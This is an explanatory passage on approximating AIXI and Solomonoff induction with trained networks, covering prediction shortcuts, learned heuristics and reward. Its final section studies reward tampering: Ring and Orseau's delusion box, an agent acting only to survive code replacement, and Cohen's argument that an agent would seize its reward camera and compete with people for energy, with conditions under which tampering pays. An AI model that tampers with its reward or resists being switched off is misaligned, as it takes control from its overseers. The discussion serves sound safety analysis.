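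Most random programs print something trivial, so the researchers chose instructions with unequal probabilities, which produced 137 times as many interesting programs. They proved that this keeps the prior universal under mild conditions, because changing the program probabilities is equivalent to choosing another universal machine. For an agent, though, the choice of machine can determine its behavior, as it did with the dogmatic priors.

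Their machine has seven instructions and prints symbols from an alphabet of 17. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols. The researchers compared five kinds of network: plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, Transformers, and recurrent networks with either a stack or a tape added for memory. They trained three sizes of each kind, using 64 million sequences per network. They also trained separate networks on two other kinds of data. They measured regret, which is the extra log loss compared with the true source's predictions.

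The first of these other kinds was sequences from random context trees, for which CTW gives the exact Bayesian prediction. The largest Transformer matched CTW, the largest LSTM nearly did, and the plain recurrent networks and those with a tape did worst. This is good evidence that a network can learn the predictions that MC-AIXI-CTW calculates. The second kind was a set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, which the networks had to learn all at once. The largest Transformer clearly did best on these. In all the experiments, larger networks generally had lower regret.

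For the random programs themselves, there is no exact answer to compare the networks with, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper bound. The universal mixture includes the program that generated the data, so the mixture's total loss cannot exceed that program's length in bits (or, if programs have unequal probabilities, the negative logarithm of its probability). All the networks had losses below the bound, although they had no access to the program. But the researchers had shortened the programs only by deleting redundant instructions, and a much shorter program might produce the same output. They call the bound loose, so a loss below it does not show how close the networks came to Solomonoff's predictions.

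The largest Transformer has only six layers, so it cannot run a thousand-step program one step at a time in a single pass. Grau-Moya and colleagues expect closer approximations to need bigger networks, but note that Transformers can sometimes replace a long series of steps with a parallel calculation that needs far fewer layers.

Networks trained on random programs also did better than uniform guessing on the other two kinds of data. LSTMs transferred best to the context-tree sequences and Transformers to the algorithmic tasks, though the gain in accuracy on the latter was small. The experiment supports the idea that networks learn some reusable patterns from random programs, but not that these networks can predict any computable sequence.

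Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested the networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. The LSTMs' predictions got moderately worse, and the Transformers failed. Genewein and colleagues think the likely cause is the way Transformers encode positions, since positions beyond 256 never occurred in training. CTW works at any length. The Transformers had learned a prediction shortcut that was nearly perfect up to symbol 256, and more training on sequences of that length would not penalize its failures on longer ones.

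### Transfer in later work

More recent work has studied which structures such training produces and how far they carry over to new data. According to Genewein and colleagues, Shinnick and colleagues found that Transformers trained on data generated by simple procedures develop separate internal modules for algorithmic reasoning.

Language models provide a larger test of transfer. A predictor can also be used as a compressor, and the table shows compressed size as a percentage of original size for two Transformers trained only on text and for the best conventional program on each kind of data. The figures come from results that Genewein and colleagues reproduce. They exclude the size of the network, which for the larger Transformer is far greater than any saving on the test files.

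| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best conventional program | 48.1% | 60.9% | 30.3% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

The small network compresses text well but more than doubles the size of images and speech. Giving every byte the same probability would leave the size unchanged, so what the network learned from text made it worse than having no model. The large network compresses images and sound better than programs designed for them, although it was never trained on either.

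Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found in *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* that small Transformers trained on several kinds of data can do well on those kinds but transfer only weakly to others. Researchers don't yet know at what network size, or with what mixture of training data, strong transfer to new kinds appears.

### Choosing actions with a predictor

The simplest way to turn a sequence predictor into an agent is to sample the next action from its predictions. This procedure does not favour actions that lead to high reward. Theorists expect it to fail by default, even with a perfect universal predictor, but proving this is still an open problem.

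A network that imitates experts perfectly can still play badly if the experts see information it lacks. Suppose one box in three is live and the rest are dead, and expert players can read a label on the back that shows which kind they have. They always press red on a live box and blue on a dead one. A network learns to predict their presses and rewards from data that omits the label.

An agent that samples from this network presses red first with probability 1/3. In the experts' records, a red press means a live box, so the network now predicts payment with probability 0.9. But the agent chose red at random, so the chance that the box is live is still only 1/3. If it is dead, the press fails. The only failures in the records come from live boxes, so the network goes on predicting red, and the agent presses it forever for nothing. Averaged over boxes, the agent earns

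$$\tfrac13\times\tfrac13\times0.9+\tfrac23\times0.4\approx0.37$$

per press. The experts earn 0.57, and always pressing blue would earn 0.4.

The network treats the agent's own choices as evidence about the world, a problem Genewein and colleagues call a causal delusion. As a remedy, Ortega has proposed that only the world's responses should change the weights on hypotheses. In the example, the live box then keeps its weight of 1/3 after the agent presses red and falls to 1/21 if the press fails, so the agent usually switches to blue. Here the rule amounts to Thompson sampling over the two kinds of box. Ortega proved that such an agent deviates substantially from its target behaviour only finitely often, but the proposal has not yet been tested experimentally.

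Unlike an agent that samples its actions from the predictor, a planning agent compares their expected rewards. It uses the predictor as the world model in a search such as ρUCT. This can lead to better play than any in the training data if the predictor is right about the effects of actions. A predictor trained on the experts' records gets these effects wrong. It estimates the value of pressing red at 0.9, so the planner always presses red and earns only 0.3 on average, less than the sampling agent.

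The planner works if the training records come from players who press buttons at random. A red press then carries no information about the box, so the network correctly assigns payment a probability of 0.3, and the two-press search from the first example again starts with red. The agent can also train on the results of its own actions, which requires a simulator or an environment where mistakes do little harm.

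At least one experimental agent that plans with an approximate universal sequence predictor has learned to play simple games, but no theory yet explains when the method should work. AIXI's own mixture avoids the confusion by definition, because its hypotheses predict only observations and rewards and take the actions as given.

MC-AIXI-LLM is a proposal to use language models in this kind of planning agent. It came up in a discussion of the plans of AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that studies variants of AIXI and tries to apply the results to practical systems. A commenter suggested repeating the MC-AIXI-CTW experiments with a language model that generates the possible actions and writes programs to calculate the reward. The commenter did not expect the result to be superintelligent, but thought it would be sufficient for studying safety properties. AIXI Labs replied that it already had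 essentially the same idea, which it calls MC-AIXI-LLM.

The brief exchange does not specify which model would predict the observations, but it assigns the action list and the reward program to the language model, and each could introduce a heuristic. In MC-AIXI-CTW, the search can try every action, so more simulations can correct a poor early estimate of an action's value. But if a language model lists the actions and leaves out "press red", no number of simulations will find it. And if the reward program measures the wrong thing, improving the search will only produce actions that score higher on that wrong measure.

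### Errors that a low average loss can hide

A sufficiently broad mixture would let the planner that learned from experts correct its mistake. Suppose the mixture also includes, with an initial weight of one in a million, the hypothesis that pressing red never gives a reward. Each failure multiplies the odds of this hypothesis against the experts' pattern by ten. After seven failures the odds are ten to one in its favor, and the planner switches to blue.

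A trained network may not reproduce this recovery, even if its average loss is very low, because long runs of failures occur in only about one training sequence in a million. If the network still predicts payment with probability 0.9 during such a run, each wrong prediction adds 3.3 bits to the loss on that sequence but only 3.3 millionths of a bit to the average. A network whose total loss averages 0.01 bits per sequence above the minimum could make this mistake for 3,000 presses in a row. The best networks came about that close to the minimum with the changing coins. An agent that relied on such a network would keep pressing a button that doesn't pay.

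Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove that this is a general problem. Let $\eta$ be the network's excess loss over a whole sequence. The network's total squared error, averaged over sources in their training proportions, exceeds the exact mixture's by at most $\eta\ln2$. But for a single source with weight $w$, the extra error can be of order $\eta/w$. If $\eta=0.01$ and $w$ is one in a million, the average extra error is at most 0.007, but the extra error on the rare source can be in the thousands. The exact mixture's total error on that source is at most about 14.

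Li and Teng's proof uses the same kind of construction as the example. It takes an opening that is rare in training but certain under one source, and replaces the predictions after it with coin flips. They used AI tools to draft their proofs and then checked them, and this construction is simple enough to verify by hand. It shows that a predictor with low loss can still fail this way, but it doesn't show how often trained networks do.

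The result matters more for agents than for passive predictors, because an agent's actions affect which sequences occur. A planner that repeatedly presses red can produce a history that was extremely rare in its training data. Li and Teng also bound the error under such shifts. If no source is more than $C$ times as common in use as in training, the average extra error is at most of order $\log C+C\eta$.

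Designers can reduce the problem by training more on the rare cases that matter. If a family of sources makes up a fraction $\lambda$ of the training data, its average extra error is of order $\log(1/\lambda)+\eta/\lambda$, however rare the family was originally. In the example, the second term is 0.1 for a family that makes up 10% of the data, compared with 10,000 for a source with a weight of one in a million. Li and Teng see this as a reason to combine random programs with real data, as Grau-Moya and colleagues suggested. But the designers must know which cases matter, and the agent may still encounter others.

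Low loss also doesn't show which method a network uses. For records of two presses, a table with two entries (0.9 after a payment and 0.043 after a failure) predicts the second press as well as full Bayesian updating does. The methods differ only from the third press onwards, where the table has no entry. The Transformers that matched CTW up to 256 symbols but failed at 1,024 are a real example of two methods that agree on the training distribution but differ outside it.

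It is harder still to show that a network weighs programs by their length, as Solomonoff's prior does. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good compression is weak evidence for this, because an ordinary compressor also favours simple strings, but only those with statistical regularities. A short program can print the binary digits of π, for example, but they have no known statistical pattern that such a compressor could use. To find out whether a network has learned a general rule or a collection of narrower ones, researchers therefore need to test it on sequences where the two would give different predictions, or examine its internal activity.

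## General rules and patchworks of heuristics in trained sequence models

A neural network that predicts accurately may have learned the process that generates its training data, or many local rules that together fit that data. Similarly, a person can convert everyday temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit equally well using the formula $F = 1.8C + 32$ or a memorised table for every whole degree from 0 to 40.

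Asking for a conversion outside the usual range, such as 60 degrees, would tell the clerks apart, because the table has no line for it. Teaching them a new temperature scale would also work. The clerk with the formula would expect the new scale to follow a straight line too and would need only two examples, while the other clerk would need one for every degree. One could also watch them work, or erase part of what they use. Erasing one line of the table would spoil one answer, while erasing the number 1.8 from the formula would spoil nearly all of them. Researchers have run versions of all these tests on neural networks.

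### Planetary orbits and the inductive-bias probe

Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse, which is enough to predict where the planet will be. Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses and also solves problems beyond orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law.

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so each position became two tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens. For one-step predictions in new solar systems, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position.

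A learner's inductive bias is what it tends to infer when its examples leave several answers open. The inductive-bias probe measures it as follows.

1. Choose a possible description of the world that assigns a state to every input. For orbits, Newton's description consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Invent a task whose answers depend only on the state, and draw 100 examples of it.
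3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples, which means training it further, and record its answers for new inputs.
4. Repeat this with 100 invented tasks. Then check whether inputs with similar states receive similar answers across the tasks, and inputs with different states receive different ones.

The orbit network did poorly. It often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states, and different answers for orbits with nearly the same state.

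Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and even there it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on force magnitudes from thousands of solar systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the star and $r$ is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples.

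| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\big/\left(\frac1r+m_2\right)$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

The search method itself works. When Vafa and colleagues applied it to a nearest-neighbour rule with access to the true state, it recovered Newton's law for all five samples. They conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This slightly overstates the result, because they drew all five samples at random from the same test set. The changing formulas show that no simple law fits the network's predictions, but they don't show that the network has five laws and switches between them.

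### Which differences a network ignores

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to the board game Othello and to a walk along a line of up to five positions, where each move is left, right or stay. From position 1, "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both lead to position 3, so a network that tracks position should treat them alike. The probe gives one score for treating equal states alike and another for distinguishing different states. On both, an uninformative model scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. With five positions, an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92, while a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68.

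The next move that each network rated most likely in the walk was always legal. This is weak evidence that the networks tracked their position, because "stay" is always legal and a network that always predicted it would get the same result.

In Othello, over 99% of the networks' top-ranked moves were legal. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, and even when it got the board wrong, the legal moves on that board often matched those on the true one. On the probe, the transformer scored 0.63 at telling apart boards with different legal moves and 0.46 at telling apart boards with the same legal moves. It had learned a coarse description of the board that was useful for its training task but omitted much of the other detail.

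Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to report which player had more pieces on an Othello board. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random parameters. A network can therefore score low on the probe and still have learned something useful about the state.

### Physics inside the orbit network

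In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning destroys the knowledge it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network's parameters unchanged and trained only a linear probe, which estimates the force as a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for full fine-tuning. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so the network's own processing accounted for much of the success.

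After fine-tuning, the network encoded speed and distance less clearly, while its encoding of the star's mass was unchanged. Internò and colleagues blame narrow data, because every star in their copy of the fine-tuning set had the same mass. This explanation fits the test on our own solar system, which has only one sun, better than it fits the five formulas, since Vafa and colleagues describe drawing those stars' masses from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's.

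Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulated supernova, networks that predicted the explosion badly contained nothing a linear probe could use, and the probe's average error was 140%. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18% by teaching the network the task from scratch.

The linear probe could succeed even if the network does not use Newton's law. To predict a planet's next position accurately, any network has to compute something close to the change in the planet's step from one observation to the next. Over short intervals, this change is almost proportional to the force on the planet divided by its mass. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from the linear probe contained an inverse-square term, but also a remainder that depended on distance and the star's mass. A stronger test would alter the force encoded in the network and check whether the predicted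 orbit changes to match, as Bush and colleagues did with the planned routes of their Sokoban agent.

Both findings can be true, because a network may contain a good estimate of the force and still not use it when learning a new task from a few examples.

### Kepler's rule or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for design choices that had kept the orbit network from learning Newton's law, and one was the 7,000 bins. Before training, tokens for neighbouring bins are no more alike than tokens for distant ones, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. As far as a linear probe could detect, it had learned this only roughly.

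Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on exact coordinates, adding noise to past positions so that the networks would learn to recover from small errors. These networks predicted orbits better than ones that used bins. What they learned depended on the length of their context. With a context of 100 positions, a linear probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2\approx0.998$) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, it could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

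Two positions are enough because Newton's law needs only the planet's recent motion. In the units of this experiment, a planet with position $x_t$ moves roughly according to

$$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} - \frac{x_t}{|x_t|^3}\,(\Delta t)^2,$$

with a time step $\Delta t$ of 0.2. A planet that was at (0.9801, −0.1987) and is now at (1, 0) should next be at (0.9799, 0.1987). On a circular orbit, its true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

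The long-context network had also found a general rule, Kepler's, which gave better long-range predictions because fitting a curve to a hundred points averages out the noise. The rule would become a prediction shortcut if a second massive body appeared, since the orbit would no longer be an ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that Newton's rule would carry over better to unfamiliar cases.

Here a short memory led the network to learn the more general law by preventing it from fitting a curve, whereas in MC-AIXI-CTW a short memory kept the context trees from capturing the true cause of some rewards. But the designers knew that two positions would suffice, and they gave every star the same mass. If the mass varied, the network would need at least three positions to infer it.

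### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Addition and subtraction have well-known general methods, such as working column by column and carrying digits. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines whether language models use anything similar. The study covered Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two versions of Llama 3. The models had to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in a single step.

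To find the parts responsible, they ran a model on one calculation, replaced one component's output with its output from a different calculation, and measured how much the answer changed. In the smaller Llama model, the parts they found accounted for 96% of its performance on these prompts. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the right answers.

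Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Some others respond when a number is even. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to such a pattern. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

Rules like these can give an exact answer when they overlap. Suppose a model is calculating 226 − 68. One rule supports results from 150 to 180, another supports those ending in 8, and a third supports those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the right answer, satisfies all three. No single rule could do the subtraction, and the model does not need to have seen this calculation before.

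If the model worked this way, disabling one kind of rule should mainly harm the calculations to which it applies. Nikankin and colleagues found that accuracy on those calculations fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, while accuracy on other calculations fell less. It didn't fall further because the remaining rules still supported the right answer. The rules also explain some errors. Calculations that the model got wrong had enough matching neurons, but together those neurons gave the correct number slightly less support.

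Further training did not replace the rules with a general method. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia from step 23,000, when it first became good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. In the earlier copies, the rules that survived to the end already accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' contribution. Disabling 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage, so Pythia had no other method that could replace the rules.

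*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found more order in one of the same models. GPT-J represents each number as a point on a helix, a curve that winds round as it rises. The point's position can encode both the number's size and its place in a repeating cycle, such as its last digit. Layers 14 to 18 combine the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$, and later layers read the answer from it. Two other language models also used a helix for the sum.

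The helix account and the narrow-rules account may describe the same computation at different levels. A neuron that responds to one stretch of the helix would look like a rule for results between 150 and 180, and one that responds to a point in the cycle would look like a rule for results that end in 8. But the helix account covers addition, and Nikankin and colleagues also found narrow rules for subtraction, multiplication and division. They chose the categories of rules themselves, and all four models process multi-digit numbers as single tokens. A model that processes one digit at a time might learn something closer to column addition.

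### Memorising tasks and generalising beyond them

The variety of training tasks also affects what a network learns. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós and colleagues trained transformers to infer a hidden linear rule from examples in the input. They varied the number of different rules in the training data while keeping the total at 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 rules, a network matched the exact Bayesian predictor that considers only those rules, and it could not solve new ones. Networks trained on many more rules could solve new ones. For smaller networks, the change came at about 2,900 rules.

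*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds of behaviour as Bayesian, with different priors. One of its tasks is to predict the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn. If training uses only two urns, one with 20% red balls and one with 80%, the memorising predictor's prior includes only those two proportions. The generalising predictor has a uniform prior over all possible proportions, so after $r$ red balls in $n$ draws it predicts red with probability $(r+1)/(n+2)$.

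The memorising predictor does better on the training urns. After three reds in four draws, it predicts red with probability 0.76, while the generalising predictor gives 0.67. The memorising predictor is closer to 0.8, the proportion of red balls in the urn that almost certainly produced the draws. If a new urn with 60% red balls then yields 60 reds in 100 draws, the generalising predictor gives 0.598, but the memorising predictor assigns nearly all its probability to the 80% urn and gives 0.8. More draws will not help, because its prior gives a 60% urn zero probability.

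Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on urns, linear rules and a classification task. The networks behaved like a memorising predictor when there were few training tasks and like a generalising one when there were many. With an intermediate number of tasks, they generalised at first, then memorised as training continued.

### Fit against complexity

Their explanation is that training trades how well a predictor fits the data against how complex it is. The memorising predictor fits the training data better, but its description has to list every training task. After $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

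$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the generalising predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorising predictor's. The penalty $\Delta K^\beta$ stands for $\ln 2\,(K_M^\beta-K_G^\beta)$, where $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the Kolmogorov complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate these complexities by compressing each predictor's code and data. They fit the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the networks' predictions. The network then predicts as if it gave the memorising predictor a weight of $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ and the generalising predictor the rest.

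Suppose for illustration that $\alpha=0.5$, $\gamma=1$, $\Delta L=0.1$ and the complexity penalty is 20. The log-odds are then $0.1\sqrt N-20$.

| Training steps | Evidence for memorising | Complexity penalty | Weight of memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 0.00005 |
| 36,100 | 19 | 20 | 0.27 |
| 40,000 | 20 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 44,100 | 21 | 20 | 0.73 |
| 62,500 | 25 | 20 | 0.993 |

The network follows the general rule for most of the first 40,000 steps, then quickly switches away from it. If more training tasks doubled the penalty and halved the difference in loss, the switch would come after $(40/0.05)^2=640{,}000$ steps, sixteen times as late. If training then stopped at 100,000 steps, the network would appear to have learned the general rule permanently.

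The formula fitted well across 72 combinations of task and network settings. For linear rules, it explained 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions on average, and for classification it matched their predictions 92% of the time. It also predicted that the time to the switch grows faster than the number of tasks. Experiments with urns largely confirmed this, although the last two switches deviated from the predicted curve.

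Researchers disagree about whether networks always memorise their training tasks eventually. Raventós and colleagues reported that above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to the general rule. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks slowly drift towards memorising even with many tasks, though under their formula the switch could take almost forever if the memorising and general predictors give nearly the same answers. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesises a critical level of task diversity above which a network never memorises. It also scored each training task separately and found that networks can memorise some tasks but not others, so a single network can be partly a patchwork.

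Two mathematical studies suggest that more diverse training also helps simpler learners on new tasks. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training loss fell with both 10 and 100 training tasks, but the loss on new tasks rose during training with 10 and fell throughout with 100. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a kernel learner, which works with fixed features of its input, with one that also learns its features. Greater diversity helped both on new tasks. It also made the kernel learner less accurate on its training tasks, a drop that the feature learner mostly avoided.

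### How far training resembles a Bayesian mixture

In AIXI's mixture too, a simple hypothesis starts with more weight than a complex one and loses weight if the complex one predicts better, as the dead box did in the two-button example. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = \gamma = 1$, the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues would be the ordinary Bayesian calculation with a prior of $2^{-K}$.

The comparison explains why more training can make a network worse at new tasks. Only the training urns appear during training, so the memorising predictor is correct there. Early on, the network predicts as if any proportion were possible, which would help it with a new urn, but further training corrects this. Greater task diversity delays the correction or makes it unnecessary.

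A network accumulates evidence more slowly than a Bayesian mixture. In the numerical example, with exact updating, the evidence would grow in proportion to $N$ and the switch would come after 200 steps instead of 40,000. A network's penalty for complexity also depends on its width, whereas AIXI's prior does not depend on the size of a computer. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks penalise complexity less and memorise more.

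An exact mixture of the two predictors would also keep adjusting their weights as it read a new sequence. Suppose it starts reading draws from the 60% urn with a weight of 0.993 on the memorising predictor. By Bayes' rule, 60 reds in 100 draws favour the generalising predictor by a factor of about 8,500, so the generalising predictor's weight rises to 0.98 and the mixture predicts red with probability 0.60. The fitted formula's weights depend only on training, so its prediction stays at 0.80. Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula only on sequences from training tasks, so their results don't show whether real networks can recover this way.

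Program length may also be a poor measure of what is simple for a network. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the two are linked, and call this assumption a crucial limitation. Column addition is a short program, but it carries digits one step at a time, which may not suit a transformer that answers in a single pass. Thousands of neurons that each recognise one pattern take far longer to describe, yet training may find them more easily. If so, a model trained to write out each carry should rely less on such neurons than an otherwise identical model trained to answer at once.

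## Rewards and learned proxies for them

AIXI maximises reward, but its equation doesn't specify where rewards come from. At each step the agent receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward, and it has to infer what causes the reward as it infers everything else about the environment. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, may use rewards to change a network's parameters without ever giving them to the network as inputs. This difference affects whether an agent pursues the task its designers intended, the reward itself, or something that was correlated with reward in training.

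### Reward as something to explain

An operator watches a cleaning robot and types a number between 0 and 1 after each job. If the robot ran AIXI, many programs would fit its history after a thousand jobs. In one of them the reward depends on how clean the room is, in another on the operator's opinion, and in a third on the number that arrives from the keyboard. As long as these programs have predicted the same rewards, their relative weights under Bayes' rule stay the same as in the prior. Their predictions differ only for things the robot hasn't done, such as sweeping dirt under the carpet or typing on the keyboard itself.

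*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) analyses what such an agent would do if it could alter its own inputs. The paper's "delusion box" is a program between the environment and the agent. At each step the agent chooses both an action and the box's program. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can make it replace every reward with 1.

Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it has one but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if the agent could earn full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

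$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that earns 0.4 per press from a blue button uses the box once it is 62.5% sure it has one. An agent that earns 0.9 per press has less to gain from the box and may wait until it is 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to become this confident, and they present their results as arguments, not rigorous theorems.

They reached the same conclusion about an agent with a fixed goal defined on its observations and about an agent that tries to predict its inputs. The predicting agent would set the box to produce a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge had no lasting use for the box, because the box hides the part of the world the agent could still learn about.

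In a second model, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. In the simplest case, it can only replace the code with a program that always gets zero reward. An agent that can set its own reward to 1 then loses reward only if the environment replaces its code, so its best strategy is to act as if its only aim were to survive.

An agent that takes control of its reward in this way predicts correctly, plans in full and pursues exactly the quantity in its equation, so it uses none of the three kinds of shortcut.

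### An experiment with a sheet of paper

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne extended the argument in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). Cohen and Hutter retell its main example in an article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. The agent can test which one determines its reward by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, and the agent will then maximise the number the camera sees.

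In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out six assumptions behind the argument.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes into account what it could learn from an experiment.
3. It does not start with a strong bias towards the source its designers intended.
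4. Experiments cost it little.
5. Some course of action would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

If all six assumptions hold, the agent has a reason to secure the camera against every threat, from people to asteroids. More energy can always reduce the remaining risk a little, so the agent would compete with people for all available energy.

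A small calculation shows how much depends on the third and fourth assumptions. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by doing useful work, and it gives probability $p$ to the camera hypothesis. Holding up a sheet marked "1" gives 1 per step from then on if that hypothesis is true. If it is false, the agent gets nothing for one step and goes back to work. The experiment is worth $p+(1-p)\times0.6\gamma$, which exceeds 0.6 when

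$$p>\frac{0.6\,(1-\gamma)}{1-0.6\,\gamma}.$$

The threshold is 1.5% with $\gamma=0.99$, 43% with $\gamma=0.5$, and 60% for an agent that maximizes only the next reward. Cohen therefore proposes short-sighted agents as one way to avoid the problem.

The calculation also assumes that nobody interferes. If people switched the agent off one step after seeing the sheet, the sheet would be worth at most 0.01 with $\gamma=0.99$, and the agent would do better to keep working. Cohen agrees that an agent without the means to gain lasting control would have little reason to tamper, which is why the argument depends on the last two assumptions.

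### When the assumptions fail

Cohen gives chess as a case where the third assumption fails. "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes the Earth, a computer on it and a program that scores the games. Since each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight under AIXI's prior, the agent in the paper example with $\gamma=0.99$ would test a camera hypothesis at most six bits longer than its rival. With $\gamma=0.999999$ the limit is 19 bits. An agent that already models cameras and computers for its work may need few extra bits to describe the camera as the source of its reward, but a chess program would need far more than 19 to describe the Earth, the computer and the scoring program.

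Designers could try to lengthen the unwanted hypothesis by holding up misleading sheets themselves and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. The hypothesis "reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button" still fits the data, but it is slightly longer. Cohen wants someone to investigate whether many such exceptions could make the hypothesis negligible. He has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption. It judges each plan by the worst prediction among its plausible models, so it avoids plans unlike anything it has experienced.

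None of the working approximations described in earlier sections meets all six conditions. MC-AIXI-CTW's horizon was too short, its context trees could hardly represent a camera, and no action in its test games could alter the scoring. The argument concerns far more capable agents, which Cohen acknowledges might take decades to build.

### Reward as a training signal

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* raises a more basic objection, which is that trained agents may never make reward their goal. He originally had in mind policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

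$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,R\Big],$$

where $R$ is the total reward of an episode and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the network gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. Take a policy with one parameter that presses a red button with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, starting at 1/2. If it presses red and the reward is 1, a step with a learning rate of 1 raises $\theta$ from 0 to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. The reward determined the size of the change, but the policy never received it as an input and contains no prediction of it.

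Turner gives the example of a robot that gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. If the robot later learns that a button delivers the reward, nothing in its training favours pressing the button for its own sake. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and leave less rubbish in the bin.

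Turner disputes the argument that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects agents that get a lot of it. He says training selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as seeking reward. He also points to evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced people who mostly pursue other things.

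Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms converge to policies that maximise reward. Turner considers these theorems irrelevant to capable agents in the real world, because they require the agent to try everything. For example, an agent that never tries a drug doesn't get the reward that would reinforce taking it.

Turner agrees that AIXI explicitly maximises reward but knows of no real training method whose limit is AIXI. His argument holds for a policy that never sees its reward, but it doesn't cover agents such as MC-AIXI-CTW and AIQI. Their programmers wrote reward into the rule for choosing actions, so these agents don't have to learn to seek it.

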